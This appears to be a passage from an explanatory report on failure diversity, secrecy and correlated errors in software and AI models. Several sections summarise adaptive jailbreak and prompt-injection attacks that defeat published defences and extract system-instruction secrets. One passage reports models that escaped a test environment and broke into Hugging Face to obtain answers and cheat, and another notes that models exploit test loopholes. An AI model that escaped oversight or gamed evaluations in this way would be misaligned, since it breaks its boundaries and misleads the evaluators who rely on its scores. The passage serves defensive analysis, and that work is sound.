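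An engineer also can't use the formula to calculate the reliability of a new system. Estimating θ(x) would require many versions of the program, and the formula gives an average over all the pairs that teams might have written. A particular pair can be much better or worse than that average, so an engineer still has to test it.

### Making the methods differ

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may then be easy for another. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the chances of failure under methods A and B, then

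P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than independence would predict.

To continue the example, suppose that each method fails on a tenth of its hard inputs, which make up 1% of all inputs. If both methods have the same hard inputs, two versions fail together on one input in ten thousand, as before. If they share half of their hard inputs, the versions fail together on one in twenty thousand. If they share none, the versions never fail together. Versions that failed independently would fail together on one input in a million. To match that rate, the methods could share only a hundredth of their hard inputs.

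Using different methods therefore helps, but independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative correlation in another experiment, which used deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

Using a different method for the second version can even make joint failures more common, if that method is worse overall. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for method A, and a version from A fails on a tenth of them. Method B fails most often on inputs that A always handles correctly, but a version from B also fails on a fifth of A's hard inputs. One version from each method will fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 of inputs, twice as many as two versions from A. An owner has to weigh how different a method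 is against how good it is, and usually lacks the data to do so precisely.

### Is a second version worth its cost?

Voting can still reduce failures when versions fail dependently, though by less than if they failed independently. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for three-version systems built from their programs, which is about seventeen times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three-version systems would have been about 0.000001, or about forty times lower still.

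In 1997 Les Hatton defended N-version programming by arguing that several versions could be worth having even if they did not fail independently. But it is hard to know what else the same money could have bought. Knight and Leveson noted that only one university experiment had compared the method with alternatives such as more thorough testing. Reliability also varied widely around the average. Some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so an owner who could identify one of the best programs might do better to run it alone.

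However, like Anderson, Littlewood and colleagues found that each further improvement from testing takes more effort than the last. Once a program has been tested for years, adding a second version might reduce failures with less effort than more testing would. They describe an experiment with industrial programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. It is unknown whether the same effort would have improved a single version as much.

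### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these calculations average over inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs in ordinary use. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the same formula to attacks. θ_A(x) becomes the chance that a defence misses attack x, and the weights become the probabilities of the different attacks, which the attackers control.

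Consider a company that runs two intrusion detectors and catches an attack if either one notices it. Detector A misses 10% of type 1 attacks and 60% of type 2. The company can pair it with B, which has the same strengths and weaknesses, or with C, which misses 60% of type 1 and 10% of type 2. If the detectors' misses are independent within each type, the pairs perform as follows:

| Pair of detectors | Type 1 attacks that both miss | Type 2 attacks that both miss | Both miss, equal mix of types |
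|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 36% | 18.5% |
| A and C | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Each detector misses 35% of an equal mix of the two attack types, so a buyer who looked only at average scores would see no difference between B and C. Attackers who discover the first pair's weakness will switch to type 2 and raise their success rate from 18.5% to 36%, but switching gains them nothing against the second pair. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend testing detectors separately on each type of attack, so that a designer can choose detectors with complementary weaknesses.

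In the earlier example, two separately written versions fail together on one ordinary input in ten thousand. That might be an acceptable rate of accidents, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders may exploit a hole intensively once they know of it, so the time until the first successful intrusion can matter more than the average rate. The system's protection depends on how hard it is to find an input on which enough versions fail together. Using different versions can make this much harder if they share few faults, but hardly any harder if they share a mistake that is easy to find. N-variant systems avoid this problem for the classes of attack that their designers built them to catch, but separately written versions have no such guarantee.

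### Programs written by AI agents

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, but AI coding agents, which combine a language model with tools for writing, running and correcting code, can now produce several versions cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification, using agents in place of students.

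They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini, and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five programs crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer.

The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. If failures were independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 115 inputs. They did so on 429, nearly four times as many, compared with ten times as many for the students' programs.

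Almost all of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 2 contains them, but their circumcircle has a radius of 4.25. If the limit is 3, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will return the wrong result.

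Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports this for a different condition, about angles, whose wording is ambiguous. But confusing the two circles looks more like an ordinary geometry error of the kind Knight and Leveson's students made.

Changing the language or the agent did not prevent the error. Among pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems. Only the programs from Codex had no failures.

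To measure the benefit of voting, the researchers formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average and a voting group on 131, which they present as strong evidence for the method. But much of this gain comes from one very poor version, which failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-version failures. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each.

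The published counts also imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three versions cannot correct this error when at least two of them make it, as happens in 31% of the groups. Since 37.5% of single versions make it, voting reduced the failures from this error by only about a sixth. If the owner discarded the worst version first, voting would lower the average number of failures from 173 to about 136.

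That version would have been easy to discard. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a one in eight chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing another thousand. Voting works without anyone knowing the right answers, whereas testing needs a trustworthy reference program. With such a reference, longer testing would have removed most of the problem that voting solved here.

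### Which differences between AI-written programs matter?

Ron and colleagues studied one small specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about thirty more tests per problem, most of them edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

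For each pair of programs, the study calculated how many tests both would fail by chance, given how many each failed. If one fails 6 of 30 tests and the other fails 5, both should fail 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 test on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on edge cases.

This comparison treats every test as equally difficult. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, varying difficulty alone makes programs fail together, so the overlap is not by itself evidence that the models learned to make the same mistakes. But failures overlapped more between programs from the same model than between programs from different models, even though both kinds of pair faced the same problems. This suggests that a common source increases the overlap beyond what the difficulty of the tests explains.

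Nogueira and colleagues also simulated voting. A single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, three programs in a vote 90% and five programs 91%. They then calculated how much of the improvement that independence would have brought the votes actually achieved. For groups of three, it depended mainly on the choice of model:

| What varies within the group | Share of the gain if all three are the same | Share if they differ |
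|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore helped most, and rewording the prompt hardly helped. But mixed groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, and using five versions instead of three did not increase that share.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. Some programs that failed different tests had the same underlying fault, so test results can make a set of programs look more diverse than it is. On one problem, 34 programs showed sixteen different patterns of failed tests, but most of them relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. On other problems, many programs used a method that was too slow and failed on the same large inputs.

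Combining models did not beat using the best one alone. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 98%, while the strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97% in a vote. Nogueira and colleagues recommend measuring the best single model before paying for several. They did not test the largest frontier models, and contest problems are much smaller and more precise than most commercial software, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. An owner who cannot tell in advance which model is best has more reason to use a vote, since it at least protects against relying on a version like the one that failed 10,469 times.

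## Does secrecy protect an AI model?

AI developers keep several things secret besides the weights. They hide the data and methods they used in training, the details of their safeguards, and the questions with which they test models. They also hide the system instructions, a text that a developer puts in front of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. The questions that separated good secrets from bad ones in ordinary computing apply here too:

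| Secret | Who shares it? | How can it leak? | How fast can the developer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every machine that runs the model, and staff with access | A break-in or an insider | Months, and a stolen copy still works |
| Training data | The developer, its suppliers and often the public | Others collect or buy the same data | When it trains the next model |
| Training methods | Researchers, engineers and managers | Conversations, documents, staff who change jobs | Only by inventing better ones |
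| System instructions | Every copy of the product | Users get the model to repeat them | Minutes |
| Details of safeguards | The staff who build them | Attackers try many inputs and watch the results | Hours for a separate filter, much longer for anything trained into the model |
| Test questions | The testers, and whoever hosts the models they test | Publication, a break-in or a record of the test | As fast as someone can write new ones |

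Keeping training data secret often offers little protection because other people have it too. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how developers can prevent theft of their models, the American research organisation RAND (2024) notes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers.

Training methods are more valuable but hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A method may be short enough to explain over lunch, and it exists in code, messages and people's memories. The experts in the study thought it highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs, to obtain methods through people. The study's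 main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it, but this makes it harder for researchers to work together.

### Stolen weights keep working

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer cannot cancel them as it would a stolen password. It can train a new model at great expense, but the stolen copy will work as well as before. Unlike a password, which is worth stealing only for the access it gives, the weights are themselves what the thief wants.

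According to RAND's figures, a thief who stole GPT-4 would avoid a training cost reported at $78 million. Running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words) in 2024, so the thief could generate about 750,000 words for $5. By 2024, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. RAND cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

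Keeping a model's weights secret stops other people from running the model without the developer's safeguards, and it makes the model harder for attackers to study. Kerckhoffs's principle is a warning only against relying on the second effect. A developer relies on obscurity if it counts on attackers' ignorance to keep its safeguards working. Locking up the weights is more like a bank guarding customer records, because the developer is protecting a valuable file and can do so with published methods and replaceable keys.

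### How well can a developer guard its weights?

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of added protection | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them | – |
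| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stored only on servers, not on staff computers | – |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult | 2 |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | 8 |

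Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the hardware makes them slow to steal. If the weights take up two terabytes and only 100 kilobytes can leave per second, copying them would take about 231 days, which gives the developer a long time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them very useful and nearly harmless to legitimate customers, while others thought they would not work and would seriously harm customers.

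In 2024, RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Its experts broadly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought level 3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND published its whole list of security measures, so a thief can read it too. But at level 4, RAND tells developers to treat details of how they protect their model weights as sensitive. This is the limited use of obscurity that Spafford recommended, as an extra layer over protections that should work without it.

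The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary. RAND had found that earlier frameworks promised security in proportion to a model's risk but had no concrete plans for it, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint. A framework describes what a company intends to do, so counting frameworks doesn't show how well any company guards its weights today.

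### Testing a defence against attackers who know it

Kerckhoffs's principle entered machine learning through research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Researchers kept publishing defences that others broke with variations on simple, known attacks, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2018. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues advised people testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows how it works and will design an attack specifically for it.

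Research on language models largely dropped this habit, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Many researchers tested their defences only on fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read while working for somebody else. For most of the twelve defences, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences.

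A reported success rate near zero may therefore mean only that the testers used old attacks. The study does not show how long a secret defence would last, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and did not try to measure the effort needed. By their standard, a defence has failed if an attacker using a cluster of ordinary AI chips can defeat it in a day. This is a sensible test of robustness, but a developer that can spot and ban an attacker within an hour might still benefit from a defence that lasts a day.

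Attackers can also learn a lot about a defence without being told how it works. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that revised its attempts over hundreds of rounds according to how the model responded. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Within ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings on, revealed all the embedded secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all of them. Developers should therefore put nothing in a model's system instructions that would do harm if users read it.

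The only defence that held was a filter outside the model, which checked each answer before the user received it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Filters for harmful content may do worse, because a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can judge whether an answer contains dangerous advice.

Hiding the weights gives limited protection against these attacks. Someone who has the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output. For image classifiers, that calculation lets simple programs break defences far more effectively than people can. Nasr and colleagues found this calculation unreliable for language models, because text is hard to change in small steps, and they generally recommend methods that work with text directly. Several of those methods need only the model's answers, which any customer can obtain. They also organised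 a competition with more than 500 participants, in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed list of attacks succeeded in none.

### What a developer can do while it hosts the model

When a developer hosts a model, the developer controls the machines that handle every request. It can log requests, limit how many an account may send, block suspicious ones and ban accounts. It can also correct a safeguard for all its customers at once. It can do none of this when the model runs on someone else's computer. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a developer explains that it hosts its most capable models and sells access to them to keep the weights under control.

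Limits and bans are useful because attackers learn from repeated attempts. Suppose an attack takes 5,000 attempts on average, and the developer bans an account after 50 suspicious attempts. The attacker then needs about 100 accounts, and each ban gives the developer another chance to work out what the attacker is doing. But a well-organised group can open far more than 100 accounts. A White House memo of April 2026 accused groups based mainly in China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to evade detection, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. With 20,000 accounts, the attacker could make a million attempts.

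The memo was about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This lets a company copy some of a model's abilities without stealing the weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explains that a company does this by sending a model millions of queries to collect training examples. RAND had already listed distillation among the threats in 2024.

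In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US AI models since 2024. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The number of tokens doesn't establish that distillation was so important, because it measures how much text the companies collected and not how much their models improved as a result. But if the accusations are even partly right, a developer cannot keep a model's abilities to itself while selling its answers to the public.

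### Secret test questions

Test questions are better suited to secrecy than a model's weights. If a question and its answer are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Keeping the questions private prevents this. If they leak, the testers can write new ones, which the leak does not make any easier.

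Testers must show their questions to the model, and whoever hosts it could keep a copy of them. People who run private tests on Chinese open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, may therefore use other hosting companies that promise not to retain data, according to *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The model being tested can also obtain the secret answers. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, as described in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and obtained secret information that they could use to cheat. Testers can replace the questions after such an incident, but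 they also have to decide which earlier scores they still trust.

Secrecy also can't prevent a model from recognising that it is in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often and also exploit loopholes in tests. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can give misleading results even on questions it has never seen.

### The case for releasing the weights

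Many people in AI want developers to publish model weights. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions an open letter from mid-2026 that argued for the importance of open-weight models. One argument for publishing weights is that outsiders can examine the model more thoroughly. A customer of a hosted model can only send inputs and read the answers, while a researcher with the weights can measure what happens inside the model and change parts of it to see what they do.

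Published weights also make safety research easier to repeat. A developer can alter or withdraw a hosted model at any time, and a second team may then be unable to check the first team's result. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps it.

Owners can also repair their own copies. If a hospital finds that a model misreads an abbreviation, it can retrain its copy on corrected examples. With a hosted model, the hospital might have to wait for a fix from a developer that has thousands of other customers and may not consider the fault important.

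These advantages are real, but publishing weights helps reviewers less than publishing source code does. A programmer can read source code and see that it does not check the length of an input. Nobody can read billions of learned numbers that way, so reviewers of an open model still find most faults by experiment.

Anderson's argument that open and closed systems are equally secure also assumed that somebody fixes each flaw as soon as testers find it. With released weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. People who don't install a repair to ordinary software mostly put themselves at risk. But someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime has reason to keep the old version if the new one refuses more requests. Owners who want a fault gone, such as the hospital, are therefore likely to install the repair, while those who benefit from the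 fault are not.

Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later. RAND points out that once a model is public, guarding particular copies of it no longer has any value. This irreversibility is a strong reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing its weights. Yet Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* that in August 2026 the US government told developers its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models.

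The argument is much weaker for a model that is no more capable than models people can already download. Withholding its weights keeps little capability from anyone, and it forgoes the benefits of openness. How long a developer can usefully keep a model closed therefore depends on how soon others release the weights of an equally capable one.

### How much time does secrecy buy?

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, compared with three months in its earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025. It compared models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better than that model. The four-month estimate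 is the average of these delays.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. These scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up even if it scored slightly lower. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the average delay rose to six months.

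The true delay may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the delay nearly eight months instead of four. It adds, however, that the outside companies hosting the open models may run them less well, which would exaggerate the difference on private tests. Epoch AI also can't count unreleased closed models.

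An average over many skills is a poor measure of any particular danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay for hacking skills at six to seven months, which matters more than the general figure to a developer worried about cyberattacks. Neither figure covers theft. A government that secretly copied a model's weights the day it was released would have no delay, and its copy would not appear in any comparison of public models.

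The figures also don't isolate the effect of secrecy. If the leading developers published their weights, the gap would close immediately, so withholding them delays general access to the newest capabilities by some months. But the length of the delay also depends on how much computing power the other developers have, how good their researchers are and how much they learn from closed models' answers. Moonshot and Z.AI, which make some of the leading open-weight models, are both on the US agencies' list. Better control of distillation might lengthen the delay, but the averages don't show by how much.

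The delay is useful only if people act during it. A developer whose new model is good at finding software flaws could give the makers of important programs early access, so that they can fix the flaws before an open model finds them too. Users would then have to install the fixes within a few months, which the owners of servers infected by Slammer had failed to do.

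## How often do different AI models share errors and weaknesses?

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't reduce the number of machines that one bad input can cause to fail. Running several different models might limit the damage, but as with separately written programs, the benefit depends on how often they fail on the same inputs. Researchers have measured how often this happens across hundreds of models.

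### Copies of one model and models from one developer

Copies of a model can answer the same question differently, because a language model usually chooses each word partly at random. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested how much this reduces shared errors by asking one model the same questions several times. Failures across these attempts had a correlation of 0.80, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they always coincide. Among six different models of roughly similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.42.

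Suppose that A and B each fail on 15% of questions. If their failures have a correlation of ρ, then

P(B fails, given that A has failed) = 0.15 + 0.85ρ.

| A and B are | Correlation | Chance that B fails once A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 15% |
| Two different models | 0.42 | 51% |
| Two attempts by one model | 0.80 | 83% |

On these figures, asking the same model again would correct about one mistake in six, while asking a different model would correct about half.

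Copies of a model may share causes of error other than their weights. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that one model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern when the model answered each question independently, but did detect one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that fixes a program's "random" choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. A company that gives every copy identical instructions may therefore be adding a common cause of failure, which it could remove without changing the model.

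On average, the failures of models from one developer are only slightly more alike than those of models from different developers, even though models from one developer usually have similar training data and methods, and one may be a modified version of another. In a test of fifteen models on a mix of subjects, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Buying a second model from another developer therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, unless the first developer's two models are unusually similar.

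### Why models from different developers might fail together

Like separately written programs, AI models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. But developers also do many things alike, and this could add to the overlap:

- They train on much of the same public text. If many websites repeat a false claim, several models may learn it.
- They mostly use the same basic architecture, the transformer.
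- They refine their models in similar ways, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly.
- Some use distillation, training their models on another model's outputs.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, discussed below, offers the first three as possible explanations but doesn't test them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about the architecture and the refinement. It found that errors became more alike as models improved, especially among models that developers had trained to follow instructions. Its preliminary analysis also suggested that switching to a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

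Distillation can spread errors more directly, because a student model can copy its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. Checking the training text may not prevent this. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a student acquired traits of its teacher that were not visible in the text it learned from. A customer who buys models from two companies may not know that one was trained on the other's output.

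### When two models are wrong, do they give the same answer?

In the largest comparison, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

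| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Options per question | 4 | 3 to 10, usually 10 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose among the wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, as observed | 60% | 42% |

They then estimated how much each shared feature contributed. Having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Having the same base architecture, which was known only for the Hugging Face models, added about 8 points.

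More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers. On Helm, agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, roughly six times the effect of sharing a developer. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, slightly less than sharing a developer. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which models and questions the researchers use.

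Averages can also hide extreme cases. Two models, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A buyer who chose this pair for diversity would have gained almost none, and could have discovered this only by comparing the models' answers.

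Comparing the observed agreement with random choice makes it look more surprising than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose models that miss a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two such models, choosing independently, will agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the questions they both miss. This is not far below the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed on Helm. If a tempting option causes the agreement, the models still fail together, but replacing one with another model is unlikely to help.

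Models can also agree because of the test's layout. Ali found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so it probably explains little of the agreement between strong models. Testers can guard against this letter preference by rotating the options.

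Open predictions avoid the problem of answer letters, but two forecasters can have correlated errors without either making a mistake. If both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both will be 50 points too low when it lands heads and 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors match perfectly because the outcome is the same for both. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built the models. These high correlations reflect both shared mistakes and events that nobody could have predicted.

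Kim and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted jobs. The models' ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. But if the human rater was unusually harsh on one résumé, every model would appear to overrate it.

### A measure that allows for chance

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions, independently of the other, they will both be right on 81%. A useful measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Goel and colleagues designed one called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

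CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each kept its accuracy but they answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, chance predicts that both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both will choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means they agree less often.

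CAPA can also use the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so an answer that is only slightly more probable than the others counts differently from one with a probability near 100%. Like Kim and colleagues' measure, it does not account for models being more likely to choose some wrong options than others.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

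This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies are not fully independent because both used the same Hugging Face leaderboard. Kim and colleagues' Helm data provide separate support. The trend may not hold for every kind of task. Nogueira and colleagues studied AI-written programs and found that the strongest models' failures were less alike, perhaps because those models avoided simple errors that the others shared.

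### AI judges give similar models higher scores

Developers often use one language model, the judge, to grade another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. Researchers already knew that a model tends to overrate its own answers, so a common precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this precaution is enough.

In one study, nine AI judges graded the answers of 39 models to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges had to decide whether each answer was right without seeing the correct solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had been right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

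Across all the pairs, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and was generally weaker for larger ones.

A judge can inflate scores in this way without recognising anything familiar in an answer. Suppose it would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly itself, and the model it grades gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they give the same wrong answer 12 times. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it gives the model 60 + 12 = 72 marks instead of 60. It gives a perfect model only 80 marks, because it rejects the right answer wherever its own is wrong.

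Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they treated one model's answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers. Goel and colleagues caution that they have shown only a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

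The same problem affects a judge that checks for dangerous behaviour. If the judge tends to miss what the other model misses, it will approve the mistakes an owner most needs it to catch.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

All these studies compare models two at a time. An owner who combines three or more models also needs to know the all-wrong rate, β, which is the share of questions that every model in the group gets wrong. The pairwise figures alone don't determine β.

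Imagine three models, each wrong on half of all yes-or-no questions, and suppose that every pair is independent. Any two models are then both wrong on 1/4 of the questions. The three together could still behave in any of these ways:

| Group | None wrong | Exactly one wrong | Exactly two wrong | All three wrong (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| B | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| C | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

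Testing only single models and pairs would give identical results for all three groups. But in group A at least one model is always right, while in group C all three models are wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Chen points out that β limits what a group can achieve. Many systems pass on the answer of one member, whether they take a vote, send each question to the most suitable model or try a cheap model before an expensive one. When every member is wrong, such a system must be wrong too, so

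accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

The limit does not apply to a system that writes a new answer from the members' drafts. It is also only an upper limit, so a low β does not help an owner who cannot tell which member is right. In group A, a system that always picked a correct model would never be wrong, but a majority vote would be wrong 75% of the time, because two models are wrong on 75% of the questions. In group C, a majority vote would be wrong only 25% of the time.

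### How often are all the models wrong?

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems that require a written answer. All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, which gives a β of 0.052 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.081). Any smaller group of these models would also have failed on those 17 problems, and perhaps on others. The best single model was right 83.6% of the time, so a perfect way of choosing among the models would have added only 11.2 percentage points.

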